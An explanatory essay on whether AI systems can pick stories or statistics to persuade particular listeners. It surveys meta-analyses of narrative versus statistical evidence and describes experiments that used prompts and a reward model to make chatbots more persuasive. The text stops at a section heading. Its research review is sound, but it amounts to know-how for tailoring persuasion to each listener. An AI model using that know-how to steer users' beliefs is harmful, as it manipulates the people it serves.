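# How AI systems might choose between stories and statistics to persuade people

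## Stories, statistics and the measurement of persuasion

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. Psychologists, communication scholars and political scientists study it mostly through experiments, and they have long asked what kind of evidence a persuader should offer for a claim. For example, a doctor who wants to convince a mother that a new vaccine is safe for her daughter could tell her about another patient, a six-year-old boy who complained of a sore arm at dinner after his injection and was back on his bicycle the next morning. Or the doctor could give the trial figures: 12 of the 20,000 children who received the vaccine fell seriously ill in the following month, and so did 12 of the 20,000 who received a dummy injection. (The boy and the trial are both invented.)

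Decades of research have not settled whether stories or statistics persuade better, and the large reviews of that research disagree. The persuader may now be an AI chatbot, which can write either kind of message in seconds, on any topic, sometimes using information about the reader. So it matters whether AI systems can choose the kind of evidence that suits the topic and the reader, whether they already do, and how much more persuasive this would make them. It also matters whether choosing evidence this way is fair to the reader or manipulates them, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

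### Narrative and statistical evidence

"Evidence" has a looser meaning in persuasion research than in a laboratory or a court. *Cultural Influence On The Relative Occurrence Of Evidence Types* (2002), a study of Dutch and French brochures, defines it as facts or opinions that a writer uses as an argument to persuade people of a claim. The boy on the bicycle is evidence by this definition, even though one healthy child proves very little about a vaccine.

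Narrative evidence supports a claim with a story or one person's case, while statistical evidence uses figures about many cases. *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) illustrates both with the claim that drugs destroy lives. A speaker could tell the story of Joan, who earned straight A's until she started using crack cocaine and within a year was in jail for theft and prostitution. Or the speaker could cite a study of 2,000 Californian high school students in which half of the crack users dropped out. Joan's story is vivid, but a listener cannot tell from it how typical she is. The dropout figure gives some idea of what is typical but leaves out what happened to any particular student. In economics, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) similarly contrasts summaries of many data points with anecdotes about single instances.

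It is less clear how much story a message needs to count as narrative. *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?*, a paper on vaccination messages, requires a beginning-to-end structure, events, a problem and usually a character who lives through them, often a first-person narrator. Some messages that researchers count as narratives contain much less. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024), in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on...*, give the example of a single line about John, 54, a long-term smoker with lung cancer. They also list other names for this kind of support, including anecdotal evidence, exemplars and personal testimonials.

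Statistical messages are also hard to define, because a message without a story may rely on expert testimony or causal explanation instead of statistics. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus make this criticism of an earlier smoking experiment by Ma and Nan, whose "non-narrative" message gave concrete details of the harm smoking does, although the theory being tested called for aggregate figures.

A persuader's evidence style is the kind of support they use: stories, statistics or a mixture. It is easy to confuse with emotional tone. Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, find only a loose match between the two evidence types and Aristotle's emotional and logical appeals. In their materials, a man asks a work acquaintance about opening an account at a certain bank. In one version, the acquaintance answers that 80 percent of its customers are satisfied. In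 the other, he describes a friend whose banker patiently explained several loans and saved him thousands of dollars. The second answer is a story, but it stirs little emotion. A statistic such as "one in ten children who catch this disease will die of it" can alarm a parent.

Researchers can vary storytelling and emotion separately. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, describes a vaccine study in which the experimenters varied both how emotional and how detailed the stories were. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) also treats storytelling and emotion as separate features of an argument.

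A persuader can also use both styles. The doctor could tell the mother about the boy and then give her the trial figures. Allen and colleagues included this option in their experiment. Graduate students wrote 15 messages, on topics such as the validity of a college admissions test, each in four versions of about the same length: with no evidence, with a story, with statistics, and with both. Some other studies don't test a story alone. *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, a Japanese study of messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (a cause of cervical cancer), compared statistics alone with statistics plus a patient's or a mother's story. Researchers can use that design to test what a story adds to statistics, but not which of the two works better alone.

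### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour

The mother in the doctor's office could change in several ways. She could come to believe that the vaccine rarely causes serious illness. She could come to feel that having her daughter vaccinated would be good, which is an attitude, meaning a positive or negative evaluation of doing something. She could form the intention to book an appointment next week. Or she could take her daughter to the clinic, which is behaviour that an observer could record. Researchers call whichever of these they measure the "outcome".

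The theory of planned behaviour, an influential psychological account, links beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in a chain. Beliefs about the consequences of an act shape the attitude towards it. *Theory of planned behaviour*, an online summary, gives the example of someone who believes that going to the gym will make them fit. The person's attitude, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have all shape their intention. The intention leads to behaviour only under the right conditions. *Health Behavior and Health Education*, a textbook, notes that the effect of intention should depend on perceived control. The mother may be fully convinced and still miss the appointment because the clinic closes before her shift ends.

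A message can change one of four successive outcomes (beliefs, attitude, intention and behaviour) without changing the next. Researchers can measure the first three with a questionnaire, but measuring behaviour usually requires following people up, so many studies stop at intention. If a study shows that a message changes beliefs, further evidence is needed to show that it also changes clinic visits. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015), a review of experiments on health messages, therefore compares statistical and narrative evidence separately for beliefs, attitude and intention.

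### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a survey found that parents who had read trial figures liked vaccines more than parents who had read stories. The figures might not have caused the difference, since people who already like vaccines may be more likely to look them up. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method in three large experiments on the political opinions of British adults. Each participant received one political issue at random and rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to treatment groups, where an AI system tried to persuade them, usually in a conversation of two to ten turns, and others to a control group that had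 no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

If both groups start at an average of 40, and the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 43, the effect is 9 points rather than 12, because the control group's ratings rose by 3 without any persuasion. Researchers can also use the first rating to adjust for where each person began, which makes the estimate more precise. The 9 points are a difference on the rating scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

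Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If the participants who most dislike a message quit halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group would have been. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment, depending on the study. As a check, they repeated the analysis using each quitter's first rating in place of the missing second one, which assumes that the message did not change their views.

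Comparing evidence styles is also hard because the story and the statistic should be alike in every other way that matters. Clark and colleagues asked 75 people to rate draft arguments beforehand for quality and for how much each seemed to rely on research or personal experience. On weight loss, they rated the story as the better argument, 5.4 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers eventually dropped that topic because they could not separate the effect of quality from the effect of evidence type.

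A comparison of stories and statistics also has to keep the claim the same. *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* concerns news coverage in which the story of a child's vaccine side effect discourages vaccination while an expert's safety figures support it. Parents may well encounter stories and statistics this way, but because the two differ in both format and position, either could explain a difference in their effects.

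Any one experiment uses a limited set of messages and one pool of people. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Guidance from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, says that every meta-analysis involves a weighted combination of estimates. If a study of 1,000 people finds an effect of 4 points and a study of 100 people finds 10, the plain average is 7, but weighting by the number of participants gives about 4.5. (Real meta-analyses usually weight by precision, which tends to grow with the number of participants.) Researchers can also look for settings that favour stories or statistics by grouping the studies by topic, audience or outcome and checking whether the effect differs between groups. The pooled figure is harder to interpret if studies define their terms differently. For example, one team may use a line about John as its "narrative" while another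 uses a ten-minute film.

### Three ways to state an effect

An effect size measures how much a message changed an outcome, or how much more one message changed it than another. Studies of stories and statistics report effect sizes in different units. An invented example can show how these units relate. One hundred parents read trial figures, and another hundred read a patient's story. Afterwards, 55 parents in the first group and 45 in the second book a vaccination.

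The difference between 55 and 45 percent is 10 percentage points, but it amounts to 22 percent more bookings. Cochrane points out that a gain of 2 percentage points could be trivial from 58 to 60 percent but large from 1 to 3 percent. Confusingly, Hackenburg and colleagues also use "percentage points" for movement on their rating scale. An average rise of 10 there could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the people moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

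The odds of booking are the number of parents who book divided by the number who do not. They are 55/45, or 1.22, for the parents who read figures and 45/55, or 0.82, for those who read the story. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The parents who read figures make 1.2 times as many bookings, but people often take the odds ratio to mean 1.5 times as many. The gap can be much wider. Richardson et al. imagine two surgical procedures after which 150 and 100 patients out of 200 have to return to hospital. The first number is 1.5 times the second, yet the odds ratio is 3. With 15 and 10 patients out of 200, the two measures are nearly equal, so the misreading exaggerates the difference most when the outcome is common.

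The third measure is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Here it measures how closely booking is related to the message the parent read, and for the invented result it is .10. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain a rule for picturing r, which is to multiply it by 100, halve it and add 50. An r of .10 becomes 55 successes in a hundred in one group and 45 in the other. The rule assumes two equal groups and an outcome that half of all the people reach. For outcomes that really lie on a continuous scale, a footnote gives a more cautious version that divides by three instead of two, which gives about 53 against 47.

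Funder and Ozer call a correlation of .10 small for a single event, .20 medium and .30 large. Many researchers would square the .10 and report that the message explains 1 percent of the variance, which makes the effect seem negligible. Funder and Ozer think squaring is misleading, and they borrow a coin game to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The squared correlations with the winnings are 20 percent for the nickel and 80 percent for the dime, as if a dime were worth four nickels. The unsquared correlations are .45 and .89, which correctly reflect that a dime is worth two. As an everyday comparison, they cite an estimate that the correlation between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose and sneezing is .11.

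Small effects can add up across people. Funder and Ozer imagine a political consultant choosing between two television adverts for an audience of 30 million, where the better advert has an advantage of r = .05. By the rules above, the better advert would persuade between 1 million and 1.5 million more viewers, though the choice hardly matters for any one viewer. An effect this small is hard to tell from no effect. By Funder and Ozer's figures, a study needs about 1,500 participants before its margin of error around an r of .05 excludes zero, and 400 participants are not quite enough even for an r of .10. This is much of the reason researchers pool studies.

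### Language models, prompts and reward models

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of writing, and chatbots are its most familiar use. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, including any instructions from whoever runs it. A prompt affects the model's answers without changing the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Another called for plenty of facts and evidence, and a third called for personal experiences and compelling narratives.

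Post-training alters the model. After initial training on general text, developers train it further to hold a conversation, follow instructions or, in this case, persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of their models on about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment so they would imitate what had worked.

A reward model scores another model's replies. Developers commonly use these scores during post-training to push a model towards replies that score well. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used a reward model to select replies during conversations. They trained it on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far people's opinions would shift. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

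A filter of this kind could learn to favour facts or stories simply because one of them accompanied bigger shifts in the conversations it was trained on. In most of these conversations it had little opportunity to do so, because the random prompt had already fixed the strategy before the filter scored any replies. An experiment like this measures how well a style works when researchers impose it. Researchers have to leave the choice to the model and vary the listener to find out whether it would choose a style because it predicts that style will persuade a particular listener more.

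## When stories persuade more than statistics, and when they do not

Choosing between stories and statistics can help an AI system persuade people only if one of them works better in settings that the system can recognise beforehand. Researchers on human persuasion have looked for such settings since at least the 1990s and have pooled their experiments in several meta-analyses. The results conflict, partly because the meta-analyses make different comparisons. Some compare stories with statistics. Others compare stories with any message without a story, such as a leaflet of reasons or an interview with a doctor, or with no message at all.

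A doctor deciding what to tell a worried mother needs experiments that compare stories with statistics. If experiments show only that the story of the boy on the bicycle works better than saying nothing, the trial figures may too, and perhaps they work better than the story.

### Stories against statistics

An early meta-analysis, published by Allen and Preiss in 1997, found statistics more persuasive than stories. Its abstract gives a correlation of r = .101 from 15 investigations. Three years later, Allen and colleagues reported the same result as r = .074, from 16 comparisons with 1,836 participants in total. Both correlations are small, so by Funder and Ozer's rule for picturing a correlation, statistics would persuade 54 or 55 people in a hundred and stories 45 or 46.

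The later paper concludes that statistics persuade more than stories and that a mixture persuades more than either. Its evidence is the experiment with 15 messages in four versions, in which 1,270 undergraduates rated their agreement with a message's conclusion on a five-item scale. Agreement averaged 17.91 for the mixture, 17.58 for statistics, 17.32 for a story and 17.22 for no evidence. Allen and colleagues had predicted this order, and their test of the whole ordering was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a pattern that strong.

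But the differences between neighbouring versions are tiny. Statistics led the story by 0.26 points, on a scale where individual scores typically lay about 5 points from the average, which gives an r of roughly .03. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error around that gap is about 0.8 points, so the experiment cannot show whether statistics beat stories. The paper also treats its overall correlation of .081 as consistent with the earlier .074, but they measure different things, because the .081 covers all four versions, from no evidence to the mixture, and the .074 covers only stories and statistics.

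Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. Their explanation is that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mostly involve thinking, whereas stories and intentions involve more feeling. They advise health campaigners to choose evidence based on which of these outcomes they want to change. By this rule, the doctor should give the mother trial figures if she doubts that the vaccine is safe, but tell her about the boy if she already accepts that it is safe and keeps putting off the appointment.

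This pattern is slightly odd because, if the theory of planned behaviour is right, some of the advantage statistics have in changing beliefs should carry over to intentions. Stories might affect intentions by another route. A story about a family who got the vaccine without any trouble could make the mother feel that other parents expect it of her, or that she can manage the appointment. Zebregs and colleagues proposed the match between thinking and feeling to explain results they already had, so it needs a separate test.

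In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) concluded from 61 papers that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when emotional engagement is high, and less when it is low. Engagement is high when the issue poses a severe threat, concerns health or affects the listener personally, and low under the opposite conditions. So a patient weighing up their own cancer treatment should respond more to another patient's story, while a voter thinking about fishing quotas in another country should respond more to figures.

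This emotional-engagement rule would be convenient for an AI system, because a persuader usually knows the topic, and often whom it affects, before saying anything. But its markers can conflict. Losing a pension, for example, is a severe threat to the person who loses it but is not a health issue.

Freling and colleagues found stories ahead on health topics and statistics ahead elsewhere, but three years later Xu (2023) found no significant difference in either group. Xu's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* pooled 65 direct comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants. The overall average difference between stories and statistics was r = .016, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) from −.014 to .045. Even the far end of the interval, .045, corresponds to about 52 people in a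 hundred against 48, so a large average lead for either style is very unlikely.

Xu found that stories persuaded more than statistics in one area of health communication, messages that promote prevention, such as getting vaccinated. Results on health topics also differed between students and other participants, so findings from this literature, which relies heavily on undergraduates, may not apply to other people.

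*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that stories raised perceived risk and intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. Video strengthened the effect of stories on perceived risk, and longer messages had a stronger effect on behavioural outcomes than short ones. Statistical messages raised perceived risk and intention when they were explicit, while stories did not need to be explicit to work.

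For intentions, this agrees with Zebregs and colleagues. It fits the emotional-engagement rule less well, because the environment is not a health topic and the harm often falls on other people, although people who live on a flood plain might be at risk themselves. There is also a conflict over beliefs, because stories had the advantage on perceived risk, which is a belief about how dangerous something is. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, a study of neutral health information, describes a similar pattern in earlier research on patient decision aids, where stories affected perceived risk and intentions more than statistical risk information did. Perhaps "beliefs" is too broad a category. Statistics might be better at convincing people that a claim is true, and stories at making a danger feel likely.

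### Stories against other messages without a story

Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, pooled 25 health studies with 9,330 participants. Every control group received a message, which could present arguments or factual information without statistics. Stories were more persuasive than the control messages, with an overall effect of r = .063. The effect was .060 for attitudes, .044 for intentions and .094 for behaviour. Only seven comparisons measured behaviour, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the effect there was larger because most of those studies used video or tailored stories.

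Shen and colleagues also sorted the studies by type of health behaviour. Stories had a significant effect when they promoted prevention or detection (going for a cancer screening, for example), but not when they urged people to give up something addictive such as smoking or drinking. The result for addictive behaviours is surprising if emotional engagement favours stories. A smoker who reads about lung cancer faces a severe threat to their own health, so all three of Freling's markers are present. The finding about prevention doesn't clearly support the rule either. Shen and colleagues point out that screening raises the prospect of discovering something bad, whereas prevention often promises good health. Screening should therefore be the more emotional topic, yet prevention is where Xu found stories more persuasive than statistics.

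Chatbots mostly write, so it would matter if stories failed to persuade in print. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for stories in audio and video but no significant effect for printed ones. Their data include Braverman's weight-loss experiment, in which the story did better than the other message when people listened to it (r = .128) and worse when they read it (r = −.223). Braverman's alcohol experiment showed the same pattern (r = .074 for audio and −.260 for print).

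Later evidence points in the other direction. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a message giving reasons and evidence. They report effects as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For small effects and groups of equal size, r is about half of d. Immediately after people read or watched the message, the lead for stories was d = .23 in print and .08 in audio and video. The print result makes it hard to believe that stories generally fail in print, but it does not show that print suits them better, because the difference between the media could be due to chance.

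The review mainly examined whether stories' advantage over statistics lasts, so each of its 14 studies measured persuasion at least twice. In the first measurement, stories had an advantage of d = .17 on attitudes and .16 on intentions (r = .08 for each), but only .02 on beliefs. Stories were still more persuasive on attitudes and intentions in the later measurements, taken two months after the message on average. Four of the studies, with 932 participants, also measured behaviour and found an advantage of .15 for stories.

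Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories persists, since the immediate and delayed figures did not differ significantly, but another of their analyses weakens that conclusion. They tested whether the advantage shrank as the delay grew from one day to 180, and they describe the slope they found, −.002, as close to zero. But that slope is per day, so over two months it amounts to a fall of about .12 in d, most of the average delayed advantage of .16. It seems plausible that the advantage lasts a few weeks, but much less certain that it lasts half a year.

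An older experiment found that statistics changed beliefs more than stories did. Baesler and Burgoon (1994), in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, gave people a story or statistics, each in a vivid or a plain version, and measured their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Compared with a control group, both statistical versions still had an effect after 48 hours, and the vivid one still had an effect after a week. This need not contradict the meta-analysis, in which stories had no clear lead on beliefs at either time. The experiment also shows that writers can make statistics vivid without turning them into a story.

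A common explanation for why stories persuade is transportation, or absorption in the story, which may reduce the urge to argue back. Oschatz and Marker tested this with the studies that had measured absorption. Stories did absorb people more, and absorbed people were slightly more persuaded. But absorption accounted for only about .01 of the immediate effect, and .13 remained after allowing for it. For the delayed effect, the path through absorption was not significant. The estimate is rough because there were so few studies, but it suggests that transportation explains less than a tenth of the immediate advantage of stories.

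### Stories against silence

The largest effects come from experiments in which the control group received no relevant message. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports r = .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five studies. These figures are about three times the .063 that Shen and colleagues found. The two reviews might seem to disagree about how well stories work if the difference in their control groups is overlooked.

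*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of films, television series and radio dramas. In 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour by amounts equivalent to an r of about .10 to .16. In 14 comparisons with a message that had equivalent content but no story, stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant for any outcome. With so few comparisons, the review could easily have missed a small difference.

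Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract an audience. People are far more likely to choose to watch a drama than a lecture on the same subject. This would help a health ministry with a radio slot to fill more than it would help a chatbot, because the person talking to a chatbot has usually already started the conversation.

Ma and Nan (2025) reviewed 30 systematic reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives*. They found that stories persuaded more than controls other than statistics, but the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics. Patients' stories were an exception, and aided medical decision-making more than statistics did.

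### The results side by side

The table below leaves out comparisons with no message, because a persuader can't use them to choose between stories and statistics. The numbers are correlations, and those for Oschatz and Marker were converted from d.

| Setting | Stories against statistics | Stories against other messages without a story | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | | | |
| Health | Stories ahead (Freling and colleagues); no difference overall, stories ahead for prevention (Xu) | Stories ahead, .06, but not for quitting addictions (Shen and colleagues) | Conflict |
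| All non-health topics | Statistics ahead (Freling and colleagues); no difference (Xu) | – | Conflict |
| Environment | Stories ahead on perceived risk and intention; statistics help attitudes in some conditions (Choi and colleagues) | – | One review |
| **Outcome** | | | |
| Beliefs | Statistics ahead (Zebregs and colleagues); stories ahead on perceived risk (Choi and colleagues) | No clear difference, .01 (Oschatz and Marker) | Conflict |
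| Attitudes | Statistics ahead (Zebregs and colleagues) | Stories ahead, .06 (Shen and colleagues) and .08 (Oschatz and Marker) | Conflict |
| Intentions | Stories ahead (Zebregs and colleagues; Choi and colleagues) | Stories ahead, .04 (Shen and colleagues) and .08 (Oschatz and Marker) | Agree |
| Behaviour | – | Stories ahead, .09 (Shen and colleagues) and .07 after a delay (Oschatz and Marker) | Agree, but few studies |
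| **Medium** | | | |
| Print | – | No significant effect (Shen and colleagues); stories ahead, .11 (Oschatz and Marker) | Conflict |
| Audio and video | Video helps stories on perceived risk (Choi and colleagues) | Stories ahead (Shen and colleagues); no significant lead (Oschatz and Marker; Rahmani and colleagues) | Conflict |

Freling's review and Xu's both divide topics into just two groups, health and everything else, which puts a pension plan, an immigration law and a brand of coffee in the same group. An AI system could learn little from that group's average about whether stories suit financial advice.

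### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews could reach opposite conclusions about attitudes, and both be correct, solely because they compare stories with different kinds of messages. Suppose statistics persuade better than stories, and stories persuade better than a dry list of reasons. A review that compares stories with statistics would then find stories less persuasive, while a review that compares them with lists of reasons would find them more persuasive.

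Individual experiments vary even more than this suggests. The supplement to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* lists what each study's participants saw or heard. In one American study, some churchgoers heard a fictional story about colorectal cancer and others heard an interview with an expert. Another experiment compared clips from the film *Contagion* with an informational message about influenza. In a Chinese experiment on chickenpox vaccination, some pregnant women watched an emotional video and others received a booklet, so the groups differed in medium as well as in story.

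Stories and statistics may also give people different information. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* describes a decision aid about medical screening that was supposed to be impartial but focused on positive experiences and left out any discomfort. If readers of such an aid become keener on screening, the storytelling may not be the cause, because a list of benefits with no drawbacks might have had the same effect. Similarly, if the doctor's story mentioned that the clinic takes children without an appointment, the mother might be more likely to go, and an experimenter could mistake the effect of that fact for the effect of storytelling.

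The experiments are also small. Xu's meta-analysis has 13,113 participants, or about 200 per comparison, which is too few to reliably detect differences as small as those in the table. Many single experiments will therefore find no difference, and some will favor the less persuasive format. Cox and Cox's experiment on breast cancer screening, which is in Shen and colleagues' data, had 58 people in each of two comparisons. The story did worse than the alternative when the messages stressed what women could gain from screening (r = −.284), and better when they stressed what women could lose (r = .191). This might be a real effect of framing, but the margin of error around each figure is roughly .26 either way, so at least part of the contrast may well be luck.

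Publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more easily than dull ones, could make this worse. Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of it among the delayed effects, although they warn that researchers do not agree on how to detect it. Rahmani and colleagues found little evidence of it. When studies compare stories with statistics, publication bias may distort the rules for when each works better more than it distorts the average. If journals prefer a clear winner, they will publish big wins for either style while ties go unpublished. The average could still come out near zero, as Xu's did, but the published studies would look more divided than the real effects are, and a reviewer would have many apparent differences between settings to explain.

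Luck and missing studies do not explain all the variation. In Shen and colleagues' data, a standard measure of how much results differ was 83, compared with about 33 expected from chance alone. This implies that roughly 60 percent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies. Shen and colleagues examined the behaviour, the medium, the research design and the participants as possible causes. Braddock and Dillard likewise concluded that something they had not identified was changing the size of the effect. Until that factor is identified, a persuader who follows the average will sometimes choose the less persuasive style without knowing it.

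The evidence for these rules is weaker than the evidence from the experiments behind them. Researchers randomly assign people to stories or statistics, but no one randomly assigns the topic, the outcome and the threat across 61 papers. Health studies may differ from other studies in their participants, message length or how often they measure intentions. If health researchers mostly ask about intentions and other researchers mostly ask about beliefs, the emotional-engagement rule and the belief-versus-intention rule could describe the same pattern. The meta-analyses also share some data. Cox and Cox's experiment, for example, appears in both Xu's and Shen's, so agreement between reviews is a bit weaker as evidence than it seems.

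### The rule that survives

The best-supported rule is that stories have a small advantage when the persuader wants people to form an intention. Reviews of health messages and of environmental messages both found this advantage over statistics. The two reviews that compared stories with a broader range of messages found it too, at r = .04 to .08. By Funder and Ozer's rule, an r of .04 corresponds to 52 people in a hundred forming the intention after a story and 48 after the other message, and an r of .08 corresponds to 54 and 46. Their more cautious version gives a smaller difference. The advantage may also be smaller outside the laboratory. In Oschatz and Marker's review, measurements taken after a delay showed stories ahead by d = .36 in laboratory experiments and .11 in field experiments, although only four of the studies took place in a laboratory.

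The other half of the rule, that statistics are better at influencing beliefs, is less certain. It seems reasonable for beliefs about whether a claim is true, and both Zebregs and colleagues and Baesler and Burgoon support it. But it probably does not extend to how dangerous something feels.

The emotional-engagement rule may also contain some truth. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus tested a related idea experimentally, which a meta-analysis cannot do. They found that statistics become more persuasive relative to personal testimonials as an issue becomes more distant from the reader. Earlier tests gave weaker support. Ma and Nan's smoking experiment found no difference in intentions. Kim and Nan (2019) found the expected shift, but did not find that each style was more persuasive than the other where they had predicted it would be.

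Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus rightly argue that the theory requires only the shift, but a persuader deciding when to switch from statistics to stories also has to know the point at which stories become more persuasive. If statistics beat stories by 6 points on a distant issue and by 2 points on a close one, closeness has helped the story, as the theory predicts, but the persuader should still use statistics both times. The meta-analyses differ on where stories overtake statistics. Xu found no difference between the two on health topics or on others, so the topic alone does not reliably show which to use.

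A persuader can sometimes use both a story and statistics. The doctor, for example, can tell the mother about the boy and then show her the trial figures. Combining the two had the highest average in Allen and colleagues' experiment, but its 0.33-point lead over statistics alone was again well inside the margin of error.

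## Why the better kind of evidence depends on the listener

Some of the unexplained variation between experiments may come from differences among the participants. A table of trial results may reassure one parent and confuse another, and averaging their responses hides the difference. If such differences follow a pattern, a persuader who knows something about the listener could do better than one who uses whichever kind of evidence works better on average.

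Researchers mostly explain the effects of stories and statistics by absorption in the story, by how carefully the listener thinks, or by a match between emotional messages and emotional outcomes. These explanations can lead to conflicting advice about how to persuade the same listener.

### Absorption and arguing back

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories change beliefs through transportation, a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events of the story. An absorbed reader loses track of their surroundings and, for a while, of facts that contradict the story. They are then less able to argue with the story, and less willing to, because stopping to object would spoil the experience. The events also come to feel a little like the reader's own, and attachment to the characters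 gives what happens to them more weight.

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Afterwards, the more absorbed half of the readers thought such violence was more common than the other half did, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two eight-option questions. Everyone read the same story, so the more absorbed readers might have differed from the others in some other way that affected their answers. In a later experiment with 258 people, Green and Brock told some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade child. Those readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs agreed less with the story. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although looking for difficult words may also have distracted people from the content.

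The evidence on arguing back is less direct. Green and Brock asked the students to list their thoughts, but the lists contained reactions such as "Horrifying", which the researchers could not sort into agreement and disagreement. *Narrative Transportation*, a 2024 review by Green and Appel, cites a later meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun, which found that people argued back less and felt less anger in response to stories than to other messages, even when the story was obviously meant to persuade. Absorption may not be the reason, since it accounted for very little of the advantage of stories in Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis. A story may instead contain fewer explicit claims to dispute.

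If this explanation is right, stories should suit listeners who would otherwise argue back, and listeners who are easily absorbed. Green and Appel report that absorption is greater among people who seek out emotional experiences (a high "need for affect") and people who already know something about the story's subject. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Readers with gay friends or relatives were more absorbed, as were those who knew fraternity life. This is a problem for persuaders, because readers with gay friends probably need the least persuading, and hostile readers may never become absorbed enough to stop objecting.

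### Careful and quick thinking

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980. It is a dual-process theory, meaning that it contrasts careful processing of a message with quick processing. People who are motivated and able to think about the message weigh its arguments, so only strong arguments persuade them. Other people rely on shortcuts, such as the speaker's job title.

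A mother who thinks carefully should find a trial with 20,000 children in each group more convincing than a story about one boy on a bicycle. If she is half listening while watching a toddler, the doctor's confident manner may affect her more than either. But a large number can also persuade someone who isn't thinking carefully, because "20,000 children" sounds scientific even to a person who hasn't worked out what the trial showed. It would therefore be too simple to give statistics to careful thinkers and stories to everyone else.

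Green and Brock argue that absorption differs in kind from careful thinking, because a careful thinker compares the message with other knowledge, while an absorbed reader temporarily puts that knowledge aside. Green and Appel describe experiments in which Krause and Rucker found that stories tend to make people process arguments less. Stories may therefore work better than plain facts when the arguments are weak, and worse when they are strong. The quality of the persuader's case would then matter as much as the listener. A doctor would do better to present a good trial plainly, but might persuade more people with a story if the only evidence is a dozen patients.

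### Matching feelings with feelings

If Zebregs and colleagues are right that stories suit outcomes that involve more feeling, a persuader needs to find out what is still keeping a listener from acting, such as doubt or procrastination.

*Verbal persuasion in marketing* (Orazi, Hamby and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis with an added experiment, tested a related idea about products. It compared thinking critically about a message (analytical processing) with becoming absorbed in it (narrative processing). Its web appendix lists 229 correlations from 129 studies between how people processed a message and outcomes such as attitude, recall and purchase. Absorption generally went with stronger effects than critical thinking did, but this advantage was about .26 smaller for practical products than for products people buy for pleasure. Orazi and colleagues recommend facts for practical products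 and stories for the others.

The recommendation goes further than these correlations support. They show that people who were absorbed in an advertisement tended to like the product more, but people who already like a product may find its advertisement more absorbing. The added experiment gives firmer evidence, because its 450 participants each received one of six advertisements for running shoes. In writing, willingness to buy averaged 4.81 for facts, 5.24 for a runner's story and 5.63 for a mixture. In audio, it averaged 5.01 for facts, 4.61 for the story and 5.08 for the mixture.

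With about 75 people per advertisement, the difference between two of these averages has a margin of error of roughly half a point. The mixture clearly beat the facts in writing, but there was no clear winner between the facts and the story in either medium. Orazi and colleagues still conclude from their wider evidence that stories do better in writing and facts do better in audio. Shen and colleagues found nearly the opposite for health messages.

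### A listener with a personal stake

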